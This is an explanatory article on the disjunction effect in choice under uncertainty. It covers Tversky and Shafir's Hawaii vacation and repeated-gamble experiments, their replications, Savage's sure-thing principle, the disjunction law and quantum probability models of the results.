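# The Hawaii vacation problem and the disjunction effect in choice

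## The vacation problem and the principle it tests

The Hawaii vacation problem is a hypothetical choice about whether to buy a holiday before or after learning an exam result. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir gave it to students and published the answers in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992). They were testing the sure-thing principle, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Under this principle, if you would choose x over y knowing that an event occurred, and also knowing that it did not, you should choose x when you do not know whether it occurred.

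Most students who imagined that they had passed the exam bought the holiday, and so did most who imagined that they had failed. Most of those who imagined not knowing their result paid $5 to postpone the decision. Tversky and Shafir interpreted this as a violation of Savage's principle. They called it the disjunction effect, in which people take an option under each known outcome but not when the outcome is unknown. In logic, a disjunction is a statement joined by "or", and a student waiting for a grade knows only that they have passed or failed.

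### What the students read

*A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework* (Aerts, Haven and Sozzo, 2016) reprints the problem's wording. In the version where the result is unknown, the student has just taken a tough qualifying exam at the end of the fall quarter. They feel tired and run-down and are not sure that they passed. If they failed, they will have to retake the exam in a couple of months, after the Christmas holidays. They can now buy a very attractive five-day Christmas package to Hawaii at an exceptionally low price. The offer expires tomorrow, and the grade comes out the day after.

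The student can buy the package, decline it, or pay a nonrefundable $5 to keep the right to buy it at the same price the day after tomorrow, once they know whether they passed.

The dates matter because, without the $5 option, the student would have to decide a day before learning their grade. Paying the $5 lets them learn the grade before deciding and still get the low price.

In the other two versions, the student already knows the exam result. In one they passed, and in the other they failed and must retake the exam after the holidays. The package, the deadline and the $5 option are unchanged, but since the student knows the grade, the only benefit of paying the fee mentioned in the problem is two more days to decide.

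### Three groups and their answers

Tversky and Shafir used three groups of participants, a design also described in Sacramento State's lecture notes *Decision Making & Reasoning*. Each group read only one version of the problem, which makes this a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design, every participant answers every version, so a researcher can check whether each person's answers are consistent.

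Each design has a drawback. People who read all three versions in a row can see what the experimenter is testing and may adjust their answers to be consistent. People who read only one version cannot do this, but a single answer cannot reveal an inconsistency in their choices. The vacation experiment gave each person one version, so it compares the choices of different people.

| What the student knew | Buy | Do not buy | Pay $5 to keep the offer open |
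|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Result unknown | 32% | 7% | 61% |

The percentages who bought come from Aerts and colleagues, and the other two columns give the figures usually cited for the experiment. The full set is supported by a rough check using Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two classifications are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. If the three groups were equal in size, the table's percentages give a V of about 0.21. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a published value of 0.22 for the original experiment and 0.30 for the 2021 replication by Ziano and colleagues.

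Students chose almost the same way whether they had passed or failed, with the two groups differing by 3 percentage points on buying and by 1 on paying the fee. Not knowing the result made a much larger difference. Buying was 22 points lower in the unknown group than after a pass and 25 points lower than after a fail, while the share paying the fee was roughly double.

The 61% figure overstates the effect of not knowing the grade. About 30% of students paid the $5 even when they already knew their grade, so they cannot have been paying for the exam result. They may have wanted to sleep on the decision, or to check with a friend or a bank balance, or they may have thought a small fee to hold a bargain was good value. There is no obvious reason why these motives would be absent in the group that did not know. Only the difference between the groups, about 30 percentage points, can therefore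 be attributed to the missing grade.

The majorities who bought in the two known-result groups were also fairly slim, at 54% and 57%. These figures don't show how many individual students would have bought after both results. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, stress that Savage's principle concerns the preferences of individuals, so percentages from three separate groups do not by themselves show that anyone was inconsistent.

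### Savage's businessman

Savage introduced the principle in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a piece of land. The businessman thinks the outcome of the coming presidential election is relevant to how attractive the purchase is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. He therefore concludes that he should buy now, even though he does not know who will win.

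The businessman does not have to work out how likely either candidate is to win, and even a badly wrong forecast would not affect his decision. Savage thought the principle could rarely be used, since people seldom find that one option is better whatever happens. But he knew of hardly any other principle of decision that people accepted so readily.

In general, the principle is that if a person prefers option x to option y when they know that event A has occurred, and also when they know that it has not, then they should prefer x to y when they do not know whether A has occurred.

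The standard theory of rational choice has a simple argument for this. In that theory a person assigns each possible result a utility, a number for how much they value it, and ranks options by their expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Let p be the probability of A. Then:

expected utility of x = p × (utility of x if A) + (1 − p) × (utility of x if not A)

expected utility of y = p × (utility of y if A) + (1 − p) × (utility of y if not A)

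If x has the higher utility in both situations, each term in the line for x is at least as large as the term below it. The total for x must then be larger too, for any value of p.

The sure-thing principle is one of the axioms from which Savage derived expected utility theory. As Aerts and colleagues explain, he proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if they had definite probabilities and utilities and were maximizing expected utility. A student who wastes $5 on a fee loses little, but if many ordinary people break the principle in an ordinary choice, expected utility theory is a poor description of how they choose, whatever its merits as a standard for how they should.

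### When the principle applies

The expected-utility argument used the same p in both lines, which is valid only if the choice between x and y does not affect whether A happens.

The sure-thing principle is easy to misapply. Suppose a student who has not yet sat the exam is deciding whether to spend the evening studying or at the beach. Passing is worth 100 to them, and studying makes them worse off by 10. Whether they are going to pass or fail, they would be better off by 10 not studying, so a careless use of the principle favors the beach. But if studying raises their chance of passing from 40% to 80%, it has an expected value of 80 − 10 = 70, compared with 40 for the beach. The reasoning failed because it treated the result as settled when the student's own choice would affect it.

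The vacation problem avoids this difficulty because the exam is over and no decision about Hawaii can change the grade. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens say that experiments on the disjunction effect usually involve an event the participant cannot control. This is also true of the repeated gamble in the 1992 paper's companion experiment, where the first bet is already over when the participant decides whether to take another.

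In the vacation problem, the relevant comparison is between buying now and paying $5 to decide later. A student who would buy the trip after either a pass or a fail gets the same trip whether they buy now or wait, but waiting leaves them $5 poorer. Buying now is therefore better whichever result they get, so by the sure-thing principle it is also better before they know the result.

This works only if waiting brings nothing except the information about the exam. If the extra days also give the student time to find a travelling companion, or to discover that they cannot afford the trip, then paying the fee is no longer the same as getting the trip and losing $5. The fee also buys that extra time, and paying it may be sensible. The problem mentions no such benefit, but a student could imagine one. The 30% who paid when they already knew their grade presumably saw some benefit in the delay,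 and for them paying the fee is not evidence against the sure-thing principle.

### Information that could change the choice

Paying for information can be rational, as when people hire a surveyor before buying a house. The fee in the vacation problem looks like a mistake because the grade would apparently not change what the student does.

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, distinguish relevant information from instrumental information. Information is relevant to a decision if it could bear on it in some way, even if only by making one option look better or the person happier. It is instrumental only if it could change which option the person chooses.

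Their example is a fishing trip. If you would go in dry weather and stay at home in the rain, a weather report is instrumental. If you would go whatever the forecast, the report is not instrumental, though it may still be relevant, since rain could spoil your enjoyment or make the drive longer. The same report can be instrumental for another decision, such as whether to take a coat.

Savage's businessman is like the determined angler. He thinks the election's outcome affects how good an investment the land is, and he may well be right. But he would buy the land whoever won, so the result is not instrumental for him and he has no reason to wait for it.

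Whether the exam grade is instrumental depends on the student. Suppose a student thinks passing and failing are equally likely, and we can measure the trip's value to them in dollars above its price. Declining the trip is worth zero.

Imagine first that the trip is worth $200 above its price after a pass and $120 after a fail. Failing makes the holiday less enjoyable, but the student would still want to go. Buying now is worth

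0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × $120 = $160.

If the student pays the fee and waits, they will buy the trip whatever the grade. They get the same $160 on average, minus the $5 fee, or $155. $80 of their enjoyment depends on the grade, but their decision does not. In effect, they have paid $5 to learn a day or two early how much they will enjoy a trip they would have taken anyway.

Now keep the value after a pass at $200, but suppose that the trip is worth minus $80 after a fail. Perhaps this student would spend the five days on the beach worrying about the second exam and wishing they were at home with their notes. Buying now is worth

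0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × (−$80) = $60.

If the student waits, they buy after a pass and stay at home after a fail. Waiting is worth

0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × $0 − $5 = $95.

Paying the fee leaves this student $35 better off on average. The sure-thing principle doesn't apply to them because they prefer to buy after a pass but not after a fail, so they haven't violated it.

| Value of the trip after a pass | Value after a fail | Buy now | Pay $5 and wait | Better choice |
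|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $120 | $160 | $155 | Buy now |
| $200 | −$80 | $60 | $95 | Pay and wait |

Waiting helps only because it lets the student avoid a trip they would regret. With even odds of passing and a loss of $80 from taking the trip after a fail, waiting saves the student $40 on average, for a $5 fee. At these odds, the fee is worth paying whenever the loss after a fail would be more than $10, so waiting can make sense even if the student would only mildly dislike the trip.

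The odds matter only for the student whose choice depends on the grade. If the student who would lose $80 after a fail were 95% sure of having passed, buying now would be worth $186 and waiting $185, so they should buy. The break-even point is a 93.75% chance of passing. For the student who would go either way, waiting costs exactly $5 at any odds, so they should buy now, as the sure-thing principle implies.

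Paying the fee is a mistake for a student who would take the trip whether they passed or failed, provided that waiting gives them nothing but the grade. It can be a very good decision for a student who would go only after passing. Both students pay $5 and wait, so the payment alone doesn't show which kind of student someone is. Tversky and Shafir's interpretation of their experiment holds only if a substantial number of the students who paid would have gone after either result.

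In their explanation, the trip is a reward for a student who has passed and a consolation for one who has failed. A student who does not know the result has neither reason to go, and so puts off the choice. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) reproduces this explanation.

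## The repeated gamble and the replications

Tversky and Shafir's second experiment used a bet instead of a holiday, and the same 98 students answered every version. They imagined that they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and then decided whether to play it again. In one version they had won the first round, in another they had lost it, and in the third they did not know the result. They could accept or refuse the second bet, but had no option to wait.

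*The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020) reports that the students answered the winning version first, the losing version a week later and the unknown version ten days after that. The second bet was accepted by 69% after a win and 59% after a loss, but by only 36% when they did not know the result.

Tversky and Shafir also gave each version to a separate group of 71 students and got almost the same figures: 69%, 57% and 38%. The students who answered all three versions always saw the unknown version last, and might have been bored with the bet by then. Boredom can't explain the separate groups' answers, because each group saw only one version.

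The bet is worth $50 on average, but many people would turn it down because they dislike the possible loss, and Savage's principle allows that. The principle only rules out accepting the bet after a win and after a loss but refusing it when the result is unknown, or the reverse.

### The choices of individual students

Broekaert and colleagues reprint the share of students who gave each combination of answers. With 98 students, the shares convert to these numbers:

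| After a win | After a loss | Result unknown | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Accept | 14 |
| Accept | Accept | Refuse | 26 |
| Accept | Refuse | Accept | 11 |
| Accept | Refuse | Refuse | 17 |
| Refuse | Accept | Accept | 6 |
| Refuse | Accept | Refuse | 12 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Accept | 4 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 8 |

Forty students accepted the second bet after both a win and a loss, but 26 of them refused it when they did not know the result. Another four refused it after both results but accepted it when they did not know the result. As Gelastopoulos and Le Mens point out, 30 of the 98 students therefore broke the principle. If those 30 had followed it, 58% of the students would have accepted the bet without knowing the result, about as many as after a loss.

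The principle places no demand on the 46 students who accepted after one result and refused after the other.

Of the 40 students who accepted the bet after both results, 65% refused it in the unknown version, compared with 64% of the other 58 students. This is odd, because you would expect students who accepted after both results to be keener on the bet than the rest, and so less likely to refuse it. A student's answers to the earlier versions would not have helped predict the last one.

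Broekaert and colleagues argue that each answer is partly a matter of chance: a person has some tendency to gamble but may choose either way on a given day, so a single set of three answers cannot prove that their preferences are inconsistent. The lack of any link between the students' answers fits this view, and is a reason to doubt that 26 people held a firm, contradictory policy. But wavering alone would affect all three versions alike, so it would not lower acceptance in the unknown version by more than 20 points, especially not in two separate samples.

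Tversky and Shafir then gave 87 students all three versions on one page, with the unknown version last. *Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition* (Surov, Pilkevich and colleagues, 2019) reports that 71% accepted after a win, 56% after a loss and 84% when the result was unknown, so the drop had disappeared. Tversky and Shafir suggested that students who could see themselves accepting either way realized that they should accept without knowing. In the abstract of *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, they use this result to support their view that people facing uncertainty are often reluctant to think through what they would do under each outcome.

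### The prospect-theory account

Tversky and Shafir also gave a more formal explanation based on prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current situation. Each extra dollar gained or lost matters less as the amount grows, and losses affect people more than equal gains do.

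A value function v turns these ideas into numbers. The one usually quoted for the 1992 paper is

v(x) = x^0.65 for gains, and v(x) = −(−x)^0.75 for losses.

A gain of $100 has a value of about 20, and a loss of $100 has a value of about −32. Suppose a student with this value function counts the first round's winnings or losses when deciding whether to bet again. After a win, playing again leaves them either $400 or $100 ahead, and stopping leaves them $200 ahead. After a loss, playing again leaves them either $100 ahead or $200 behind, and stopping leaves them $100 behind.

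| First round | Value of playing again | Value of stopping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 0.5 × v($400) + 0.5 × v($100) = 34.5 | v($200) = 31.3 | +3.2 |
| Lost | 0.5 × v($100) + 0.5 × v(−$200) = −16.6 | v(−$100) = −31.6 | +15.0 |
| Unknown, and ignored | 0.5 × v($200) + 0.5 × v(−$100) = −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The student accepts after a win because even a loss in the second round would leave them ahead. They accept after a loss because a win could put them ahead, and because a second $100 loss would hurt less than the first did.

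The last row also assumes that a student who does not know the result of the first round sets that round aside and judges the second bet as if it were the only one. Judged this way, the bet is very slightly unattractive, so the student refuses it. If the student instead worked through both possible results, playing again would be better by 3.2 in one case and by 15.0 in the other, an average gain of about 9, and the student would accept. The student therefore violates the sure-thing principle by failing to work through both results, not because of the value function.

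This account is neat, but some of its predictions fit the data poorly. It implies a much stronger reason to play again after a loss than after a win, yet the 1992 students were somewhat more willing to play after a win, as Broekaert and colleagues note. It also predicts that people become keener to play again after a known result as the stakes rise, but Broekaert and colleagues' participants became less keen.

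The refusal in the unknown version is also fragile. With the same value function and a loss half the size of the prize, the student would refuse a single bet only if the prize were above about $181, and the actual prize of $200 is only slightly more than that. Anyone a little bolder, or playing for a little less, would take the bet in all three versions and show no disjunction effect. This matters for the replications because most changed either the stakes or the kind of person playing.

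### Kühberger, Komunska and Perner

Kühberger, Komunska and Perner ran four experiments at the University of Salzburg in 2001. They used the original stakes, converted to Austrian schillings, and then stakes a tenth as large. In one experiment the students believed that they were risking their own money, and the experimenters cancelled their debts at the end. Surov and colleagues list the acceptance rates:

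| Stakes | Design | After a win | After a loss | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Between-subjects | 60% | 47% | 47% |
| One tenth | Between-subjects | 83% | 70% | 62% |
| One tenth | Within-subjects | 80% | 37% | 43% |
| One tenth, real money | Between-subjects | 68% | 32% | 38% |

None of the four experiments produced a significant disjunction effect. When the stakes were small and imaginary and a separate group saw each version, acceptance was lowest among people who didn't know the outcome of the first gamble, as in 1992, but a clear majority of them still took the second bet. The prospect-theory account implies roughly this pattern for a bet this small.

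In the two experiments at the bottom of the table, most students refused the bet after a loss. Both experiments are therefore weak tests of the principle, which applies only to people who make the same choice after both results. In the within-subjects experiment, only 13 of the 35 students accepted after both, and three of those 13 refused when the result was unknown.

Broekaert and colleagues interpret the real-money experiment as a sign that small cash stakes do not change how people behave. That seems too strong, because with the same stakes and design, 70% accepted the second gamble after an imaginary loss and 32% after a real one. The students who agreed to risk their own money may also have been bolder than usual, which would make the 32% more surprising.

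### From Kansas to Bengaluru and Saint Petersburg

Lambdin and Burdsal (2007), in *The disjunction effect reexamined*, came closer to the original result. They gave 55 people at Wichita State University all three versions of a coin-toss bet in random order. Of these, 64% accepted after a win, 47% after a loss, and 38% when the result was unknown. Lambdin and Burdsal held that the principle can be tested only on people who accept after both known results. Twenty-one people did so, and nine of them refused in the unknown version.

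They also ran two experiments with weighted dice and different odds and stakes. In one, acceptance was again lowest when the first outcome was unknown, at 24%, compared with 53% after a win and 38% after a loss. In the other, 60% accepted when the outcome was unknown, between the 73% after a win and the 49% after a loss.

Two later studies looked for cultural differences. Mukhopadhyay, Nagaraj and Roy (2017), in *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence*, tossed a real coin for 101 engineering students in Bengaluru. The first bet paid 100 rupees or cost 50, and the second doubled those amounts. They told 70 students the result of the first toss and kept it from the other 31. The share who wanted to play again was 76% after a win, 58% after a loss and 55% when they weren't told the result. The difference between the last two figures is equivalent to about one of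 the 31 students changing their answer.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues concluded that women showed the effect and men did not. Without knowing the first gamble's result, 7 of the 17 women (41%) and 10 of the 14 men (71%) played again. I would not base a theory of gender or of Indian culture on samples this small.

Surov and colleagues ran their own experiment with 85 students at a technical school in Saint Petersburg. Each student made seven decisions, drawn from the three versions in random order. They accepted the second gamble 30% of the time after a win, 24% after a loss and 17% when the result was unknown. Acceptance was lowest in the unknown version, as in the original experiment. Unlike the American students, the Russian students mostly refused in all three versions.

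### Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos

Broekaert and colleagues suspected that the order of the questions and people's attitude to risk might explain why the results varied so much. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They offered them imaginary bets of five sizes, from winning $50 or losing $25 to winning $400 or losing $200.

In their first experiment, 94 people answered every version in random order, and two other groups, of 118 and 114, were asked about either known or unknown results. Neither design produced a disjunction effect. In the separate groups, people offered the smallest bet were more willing to play when the result was unknown (87%, compared with 68% after a win and 71% after a loss), but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing five bets.

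The second experiment was much larger, with 1,119 complete sets of answers. Broekaert and colleagues analyzed the 822 people who passed their attention checks. About half answered the known-result versions first and half the unknown-result versions first. For the original $200 and $100 stakes, their data give these rates:

| Order of the questions | After a win | After a loss | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
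| Known results first | 60% | 73% | 67% |
| Unknown result first | 58% | 65% | 70% |

Neither row shows the 1992 pattern, in which acceptance was lowest when the result was unknown. Acceptance in the unknown version fell between the other two rates when the known results came first, and was higher than both when the unknown result came first.

Each person had also decided ten times whether to take a bet with no earlier round. Broekaert and colleagues separated the 393 people who accepted all ten bets from the 429 who refused at least one. Those who accepted all ten showed no disjunction effect in either order. Among the more cautious group, people who answered the known-result versions first were a little less willing to play when the result was unknown. The evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.045, or 0.062 after a correction for tied scores). Cautious people who answered the unknown-result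 versions first were clearly more willing to play when the result was unknown.

Only cautious people showed any drop, which fits Tversky and Shafir's account. They argue that people refuse in the unknown version because they would refuse the bet on its own, and nearly half of this sample never refused it on its own.

The rise is harder to explain. Tversky and Shafir attributed the 84% acceptance on their single page to students having just seen that they would accept either way. That explanation does not cover the cautious people who started with the unknown versions, because they had not yet considered a win or a loss. Broekaert and colleagues speculate that cautious people become less willing to take the later bets after imagining actual losses.

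Broekaert and colleagues' data can also be used to compare individuals across the studies, by counting how many of those who accepted after both known results refused when the result was unknown.

| Study | Accepted after both results | Share of these who refused when unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 40 of 98 | 65% |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 13 of 35 | 23% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 21 of 55 | 43% |
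| Broekaert and colleagues, first experiment | 28% of 94 | 18% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 45% of 407 | 18% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown result first | 39% of 415 | 17% |

The original figure is far above the rest. However, Tversky and Shafir spread their versions over two and a half weeks, while the later studies presented theirs side by side or within a few minutes of each other, which makes it easier to answer consistently. So these within-subjects studies do not show that the 1992 result was a fluke. Repeating the between-subjects version gives better evidence on whether it was.

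### The 2021 replication of both problems

In *Replication*, Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated both the vacation problem and the gamble with 890 participants. They kept close to the original materials and also compared people who saw one version of a problem with people who answered every version.

They reported their results as Cramér's V, the measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. The original gamble shows how it works. Across the three separate groups of 71, an average of 54.7% accepted. If the version had made no difference, about 39 people in each group would have accepted and 32 refused. The chi-square statistic adds up how far the real numbers are from these expected ones, and here it comes to about 14. For a choice between two options, V is the square root of chi-square divided by the number of people:

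V = √(14 / 213) ≈ 0.26.

| Problem | V in 1992 | V in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii vacation | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Repeated gamble | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The vacation result replicated and was, if anything, stronger, but the gamble result did not replicate. Its new value of 0.11 is below the 95% confidence interval for the original, which FORRT's atlas entry for *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* gives as 0.14 to 0.39.

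Cramér's V measures any difference among the three groups, so a high value doesn't show that the unknown group differed from both of the others. Kühberger and colleagues' real-money rates of 68%, 32% and 38% would give a V of about 0.32 if the groups were equal in size. That is higher than in the original study, but there was no disjunction effect, only a big difference between winning and losing.

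If the groups are equal in size, a V of 0.11 means that acceptance in the unknown group can be at most about 12 points below the average of the other two. In 1992 the gap was 25 points. The gamble may still produce a small effect, but Ziano and colleagues did not find one close to the original size.

FORRT classifies the replication as mixed and lists no others. But its list omits the 2001 and 2007 studies, so it is a poor guide to whether anyone has repeated the experiments since.

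### Why the vacation result might be sturdier

The most obvious difference between the problems is that only the vacation problem lets students pay to delay the decision. Students who did not know their grade bought the vacation less often because they paid to wait, and few of them turned it down. In the gamble, a student who wants to wait can only refuse, which means giving up a bet worth $50 on average. A student with a mild wish to know the result first could easily be willing to pay $5 to wait but not to give up $50.

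The gamble also requires participants who would refuse the bet on its own but accept it after either a win or a loss. Many people in the later samples were too bold or too cautious for that. The vacation problem is less demanding because the holiday is a bargain and the fee is trivial.

The fee also makes the vacation result harder to interpret, because students who would go only after a pass have good reason to pay it, and every replication would include such students. An experiment could separate the explanations by letting people pay a small fee to see the result of the first bet before deciding on the second, and by asking the same people, some weeks apart, what they would do after a win and after a loss.

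## What group percentages show about individuals

Researchers have used the name "disjunction effect" for both an individual-level effect and a group-level pattern. In the individual-level effect, a person makes the same choice under both known outcomes but a different one when the outcome is unknown. In the group-level pattern, a smaller share of people choose an option when the outcome is unknown than under either known outcome. Only the individual-level effect violates Savage's principle.

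Tversky and Shafir used what most students chose in each version to infer that individuals show the effect. But Lambdin and Burdsal pointed out in 2007 that the majority who accept the second bet after a win need not be the same people as the majority who accept it after a loss.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens imagine a population in which half the people would bet again only if they knew they had won, perhaps because they enjoy playing with their winnings. The other half would bet again only if they knew they had lost, perhaps to win the money back. The share who bet is then 50% after a win, 50% after a loss and 0% when the result is unknown. The group shows a large disjunction effect, yet nobody violates the sure-thing principle, because it restricts only people who would make the same choice after either result.

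Lambdin and Burdsal concluded that a between-subjects experiment cannot reveal a violation. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens show that it can, but only if the percentages pass a much stricter test.

### The disjunction law

Suppose that 90% of people would bet again after a win and 80% after a loss. Then 10% would refuse after a win and 20% after a loss. If these two groups don't overlap, 30% would refuse after at least one result, and any overlap would lower that figure. So at least 70% would bet after either result, and under the sure-thing principle they should also bet when they don't know the result. If fewer than 70% do, at least one person has violated the principle.

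Now let W, L and U be the shares who bet after a win, after a loss and when the result is unknown. At most (1 − W) + (1 − L) of the people would refuse after at least one known result. The share who would bet after both is therefore at least

1 − (1 − W) − (1 − L) = W + L − 1,

and U cannot be lower than this if everyone obeys the principle. The same reasoning applied to refusals gives an upper limit. At least 1 − W − L of the people would refuse after both results, and they should refuse when they do not know, so U cannot be higher than W + L. Together,

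W + L − 1 ≤ U ≤ W + L.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call this the disjunction law. For both 1992 problems, the upper limit is above 100%, so only the lower limit can be violated.

| Problem (separate groups) | Known results | Lowest share the law allows | Share when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii vacation (bought) | 54% and 57% | 11% | 32% |
| Repeated gamble (accepted) | 69% and 57% | 26% | 38% |

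Neither result comes close to the limit, so neither proves that anyone was inconsistent. It is always possible to describe a population of consistent people who would produce percentages within the limits, and Gelastopoulos and Le Mens prove this by constructing one. For the vacation problem, their method gives the following 100 students:

| Students | After a pass | After a fail | Result unknown |
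|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 22 | Buy | Do not buy | Do not buy |
| 25 | Do not buy | Buy | Do not buy |
| 21 | Do not buy | Do not buy | Do not buy |

These students reproduce the 54%, 57% and 32% exactly, and none of them breaks the principle.

Group percentages can also fall within the limits when every individual is inconsistent. Suppose half the people would bet after learning either result but not when the result is unknown, and the other half would bet only when it is unknown. Then 50% would bet in each of the three cases, which satisfies the law.

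The consistent population in the table is possible but not very plausible, because only 21 of its 100 students would hold back from buying after both results. In the experiment, about 30% paid the $5 after a pass and about 30% after a fail, and a student who wants two more days to decide would presumably want them with either grade. If the same 30% would pay either way, then at most 46 + 43 − 30 = 59% of students would hold back after at least one result, and at least 41% would buy after both. Only 32% bought without knowing their grade, so on this assumption at least 9% of the students broke the principle. However, with fewer than 70 students in each group, a gap that small could easily be chance.

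The acceptance rates listed earlier for the gamble replications also all fall within the limits. The rates in another of Shafir and Tversky's 1992 experiments, which used the prisoner's dilemma, do violate the law. In this game each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Nasu and Maruyama (2026) report in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* that players defected 97% of the time when they knew their opponent had defected, 84% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 63% when they did not know. The lower limit is 81%, so some of the players must have been inconsistent. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens list this experiment among those whose conclusions need rechecking, but its conclusion passes their own test.

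### Individual answers and chance

The 98 students who answered all three versions of the gamble provide better evidence, because their individual answers show that 30 of them broke the sure-thing principle. Their group percentages alone would not show that anyone did. Since 69% accepted after a win and 59% after a loss, as few as 69 + 59 − 100 = 28% could have accepted in both cases. The principle would then require only that 28% to accept when the result was unknown, and 36% did.

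Broekaert and colleagues doubt that such counts mean much, because they think each answer is partly random. They also criticize Lambdin and Burdsal for singling out the people who accepted after both known results, because this treats partly random answers as fixed preferences.

The 1992 answers fit this view remarkably well. Suppose every student had a 69% chance of accepting after a win, 59% after a loss and 36% when the result was unknown, and decided afresh each time. The expected number who accept after both known results and refuse in the unknown version is

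98 × 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64 ≈ 26,

and the actual number was 26. The predictions for the other seven combinations of answers are also right to within about one student.

However, these tendencies would still conflict with the principle. If all the students had them, each one was more likely than not to accept after either a win or a loss, but more likely than not to refuse when they did not know the outcome. The inconsistency would then be in everyone's tendencies rather than in the answers of 30 people.

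The randomness could also come from students who have firm preferences that obey the principle but sometimes give the wrong answer by mistake. Such a student must make at least one mistake to accept after both known results and refuse in the unknown version. If the chance of a mistake is e for each answer, and e is below one half, the chance of this combination is at most e(1 − e)². That is never more than about 15%, because a very careless student would usually make other mistakes as well. Mistakes would therefore explain at most 14 or 15 of the 98 students on average, but 26 gave this combination of answers.

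Slips explain the later results much better. In Broekaert and colleagues' second experiment, 8% of people gave this combination when the known results came first and 6.5% when the unknown result came first. A slip rate of roughly one in ten would be enough to produce these percentages. Broekaert and colleagues found no evidence that their participants violated the sure-thing principle, even where the group percentages shifted.

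To tell whether a student is wavering or inconsistent, an experimenter would have to ask that student each version of the problem many times, with enough other questions in between that the student could not just repeat earlier answers.

### The law of total probability

Some researchers have drawn a larger conclusion from the group percentages, which is that they break a law of probability. The law of total probability states that the overall chance of something is the average of its chances in each possible case, weighted by how likely the cases are. For the vacation problem, it appears to give

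P(buy) = P(pass) × P(buy | pass) + P(fail) × P(buy | fail),

where P(buy | pass) is the probability of buying given a pass. If we put in 54% and 57% for the two cases, the answer has to lie between them whatever the chance of passing. The observed share was 32%. Aerts and colleagues conclude that both the vacation problem and the gamble violate the law, and Pisano and Sozzo (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, make the same claim.

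Gelastopoulos and Le Mens reply that telling someone an outcome is different from conditioning on it. Conditioning on a pass means looking only at the students who passed, without changing what they know. Some of the students still waiting for their grade have passed and others have failed, but they don't know which, so we should expect 32% of each group to buy. The average across the two groups is then also 32%, as the law requires.

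The law of total probability also holds among the students who know their grade. If half of them passed, 55.5% would buy overall. The apparent violation comes from combining the 32% from students who don't know their grade with the 54% and 57% from students who do. Probability theory doesn't require people to behave the same way before and after they receive information. For example, people buy more umbrellas after hearing a forecast of rain.

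This reply seems right, and it makes the dispute about the law of total probability largely irrelevant to whether people are rational. A population can satisfy the law while everyone in it breaks the sure-thing principle, as in the example where all three shares were 50%. Broekaert and colleagues, who are more careful than most, ask readers to take "violation of the law" to mean that a prediction derived from the law failed. That prediction also assumes that people who do not know the result behave like a mixture of people who do.

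Gelastopoulos and Le Mens acknowledge a limit to the reply. In some related experiments, researchers ask participants to guess the outcome before choosing but do not reveal it. The argument about revealing outcomes does not cover these experiments, because a guess gives participants no new information.

### Quantum probability models

The supposed violation has been a main reason for modeling choices with quantum probability. These models use the mathematics of quantum theory but do not depend on any quantum process in the brain.

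In Aerts and colleagues' version, an arrow of length one represents what the student knows. Arrow A stands for having passed, and arrow B, at right angles to A, stands for having failed. To represent a student who does not know the result, you add the two arrows and scale the sum back to length one. To find the probability of buying, you project the student's arrow onto the part of the space that stands for buying and square the length of the result.

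The order of these steps matters. Squaring a sum gives an extra cross term, just as (a + b)² is a² + b² plus 2ab. In quantum theory this is called interference, and it can be positive or negative. For the vacation problem,

0.32 = ½ × (0.54 + 0.57) − 0.235,

so the interference term is −0.235. For the 98 students who played the gamble, it is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. Busemeyer and Bruza, whom *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* quotes, compare this to two waves cancelling out. The student's two reasons for going, reward and consolation, somehow leave them with none.

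The size of the interference term is fitted to the data it is meant to explain, not predicted in advance. The models express it as an angle. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* gives 114° for the vacation problem, and Aerts and colleagues give 122° for the same three percentages because they scale the interference differently. The first work acknowledges that parameters fitted in this way describe the results and do not necessarily explain them.

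Such a model also cannot fit every set of percentages. The probability of not buying is the squared length of a weighted sum of two arrows, which cannot exceed the sum of the two separate probabilities of not buying. For the vacation problem these are 0.46 and 0.43, so the probability of not buying is at most 0.89 and the probability of buying is at least 0.11, which is exactly the lower limit of the disjunction law. Any percentages that the model can fit could therefore have come from people who all obey the sure-thing principle. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players cannot all have obeyed it, and the model cannot fit the result. Under the model, at most 3 + 16 = 19% could cooperate without knowing the opponent's move, but 37% did.

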